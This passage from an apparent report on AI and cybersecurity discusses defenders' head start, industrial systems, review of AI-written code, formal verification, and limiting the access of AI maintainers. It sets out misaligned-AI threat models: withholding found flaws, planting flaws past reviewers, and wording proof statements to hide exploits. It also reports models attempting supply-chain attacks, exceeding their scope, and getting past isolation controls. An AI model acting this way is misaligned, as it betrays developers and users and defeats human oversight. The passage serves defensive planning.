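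Defenders' head start can be short. Glasswing began in April 2026, and *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), published in May, reports that the AI Security Institute had already found GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Mythos. A month may be long enough to search a program and write patches, but it isn't long enough for most organisations to install them. Early access therefore helps most with software that its makers can update directly on users' machines, such as browsers.

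It also mainly helps the organisations that get it. *The dual-use gap*, an essay criticising Mozilla's optimism, objects to treating security as a contest between a good model and a bad one, and asks who guarantees that the good one defends everybody. Even with equal access, defenders may get less out of a model. Dave Chismon of the NCSC says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent breaks something, while a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its live systems.

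A misaligned AI system that attacks may have a head start over defenders. Its developer has it before anyone else does, when it may be the most capable model in existence. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during internal testing. Outside defenders would have only weaker models, and the developer's best tool for hardening its own systems would be the model that might attack them. A misaligned model could report most of the flaws it found and withhold a few for its own use.

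Developers would then have to rely on an older model that they trust more. Full access to the code and a lot of computing time could make up for some of its weakness. If it has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in each search, and the searches are independent, 60 searches would find the flaw about 95% of the time. But more searches won't help if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw. The older model's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether more capable models find the same flaws sooner or find different ones, which the tests so far don't settle.

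### Old and embedded systems

An attacker that needs only one way in can ignore well-maintained software and look for software that nobody has updated. AI has already found widespread flaws in internet-connected devices more quickly and cheaply than people could (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). When a device can't receive patches, finding its flaws helps attackers more than owners.

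Industrial equipment is a particular worry. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. In one scenario, they got from a compromised system at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The test shows that unfamiliar equipment is not much of an obstacle to current models, but it doesn't measure how often a real plant would stop them.

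Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that if a control system can't be patched within days, its exposure to the internet is the one thing its owner can change in time. The earlier example with 100 routes shows how much disconnecting could help. The more capable attacker below can use each route with a probability of 5% instead of 1%.

| Chance that at least one route works | 100 routes | 10 routes |
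|---|---|---|
| Today's attacker | 63% | 10% |
| More capable attacker | 99% | 40% |

In this example, an organisation with ten routes is safer against the stronger attacker than one with 100 routes is against the weaker one. The figures assume that the routes are independent. In practice, the last few connections are often ones an organisation can't do without. But closing a route also removes the undiscovered flaws behind it, so doing this is unusually valuable against an attacker whose abilities nobody can predict.

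### Independent checks on AI-written changes

Checks on AI-written code have a second purpose if the author might be misaligned. They can reveal that something is wrong with the author.

If a misaligned agent plants 20 flaws and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. A second reviewer who catches 90% of what the first one misses lowers that chance to 18%, but if both have the same blind spots, it stays at 88%.

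This is less bad for defenders than it looks, because even one such reviewer will almost certainly find some of the agent's 20 flaws. A cautious agent would plant only one, which has a 10% chance of getting past one reviewer and a 1% chance of getting past two. Buterin makes a similar point about attacks in general, that a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

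The deterrent works only if people recognise the flaw they catch as deliberate. Agents introduce many security flaws by accident, and a planted one can look the same. If maintainers only fix it, the agent can try again. Planted flaws would stand out more if accidental ones were rarer, so better AI coding would help here even if no accidental flaw ever led to a break-in. Projects could also record which system introduced each flaw and look for agents whose flaws are unusually useful to an attacker.

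### Formal verification of small, critical parts

To verify a program formally, someone writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and software then checks a proof that it always does it. For the last-name program at the start of this report, the statement could be that the program never writes more than 20 characters into the space for the name.

A valid proof rules out a whole kind of failure, however capable a later attacker is, whereas a search rules out only the flaws that the searcher could find. The proof can come from an AI system that nobody trusts, because the checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow.

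The statement being proved still needs a trustworthy author. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) warns that AI-written proofs in mathematics are very sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that human experts often have to check the wording. A misaligned AI that wrote both the statement and the proof could leave out of the statement what it wanted to exploit.

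People can check a short statement about a small component far more easily than a description of everything a hospital's software should do. Good candidates for verification are the programs that check updates and the sandboxes that contain untrusted code, since many attacks have to get past them. Buterin also favours having only a small amount of code that everyone has to trust. He wants to extend verification to hardware, because a proof about software assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. Proofs about an update checker usually also assume that nobody can forge a signature, and the discoveries in cryptography are a reminder that such assumptions can fail.

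### Limits on what AI maintainers can reach

An agent that can write, approve and publish a patch without waiting for anyone will repair flaws fastest, but it could also send a planted flaw to every user. Since slow repair is one of the main obstacles to hardening, project teams will be tempted to give agents more access than they need.

Recent tests suggest that this would be risky even with models that aren't generally malicious. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on open-source maintainers during testing, and that independent tests found it had exceeded its permitted scope.

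Many of the benefits require little access. An agent can search a copy of the code, write a patch and test it on a machine with no network connection and no passwords. Someone else can then approve the change, and a separate system can hold the key for publishing it. This slows urgent fixes somewhat, but a misaligned agent would have to get a fault past a check before it could be released. Separate permissions for each project would also help, because one agent with standing access to 1,000 projects is a single route into all of them.

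Software enforces these limits, and OpenAI's models got past such controls in July. The programs that isolate AI systems and guard their credentials should therefore be among the first to be hardened and, where possible, formally verified. A misaligned system would start out close to flaws in these programs that an outside attacker might never reach.
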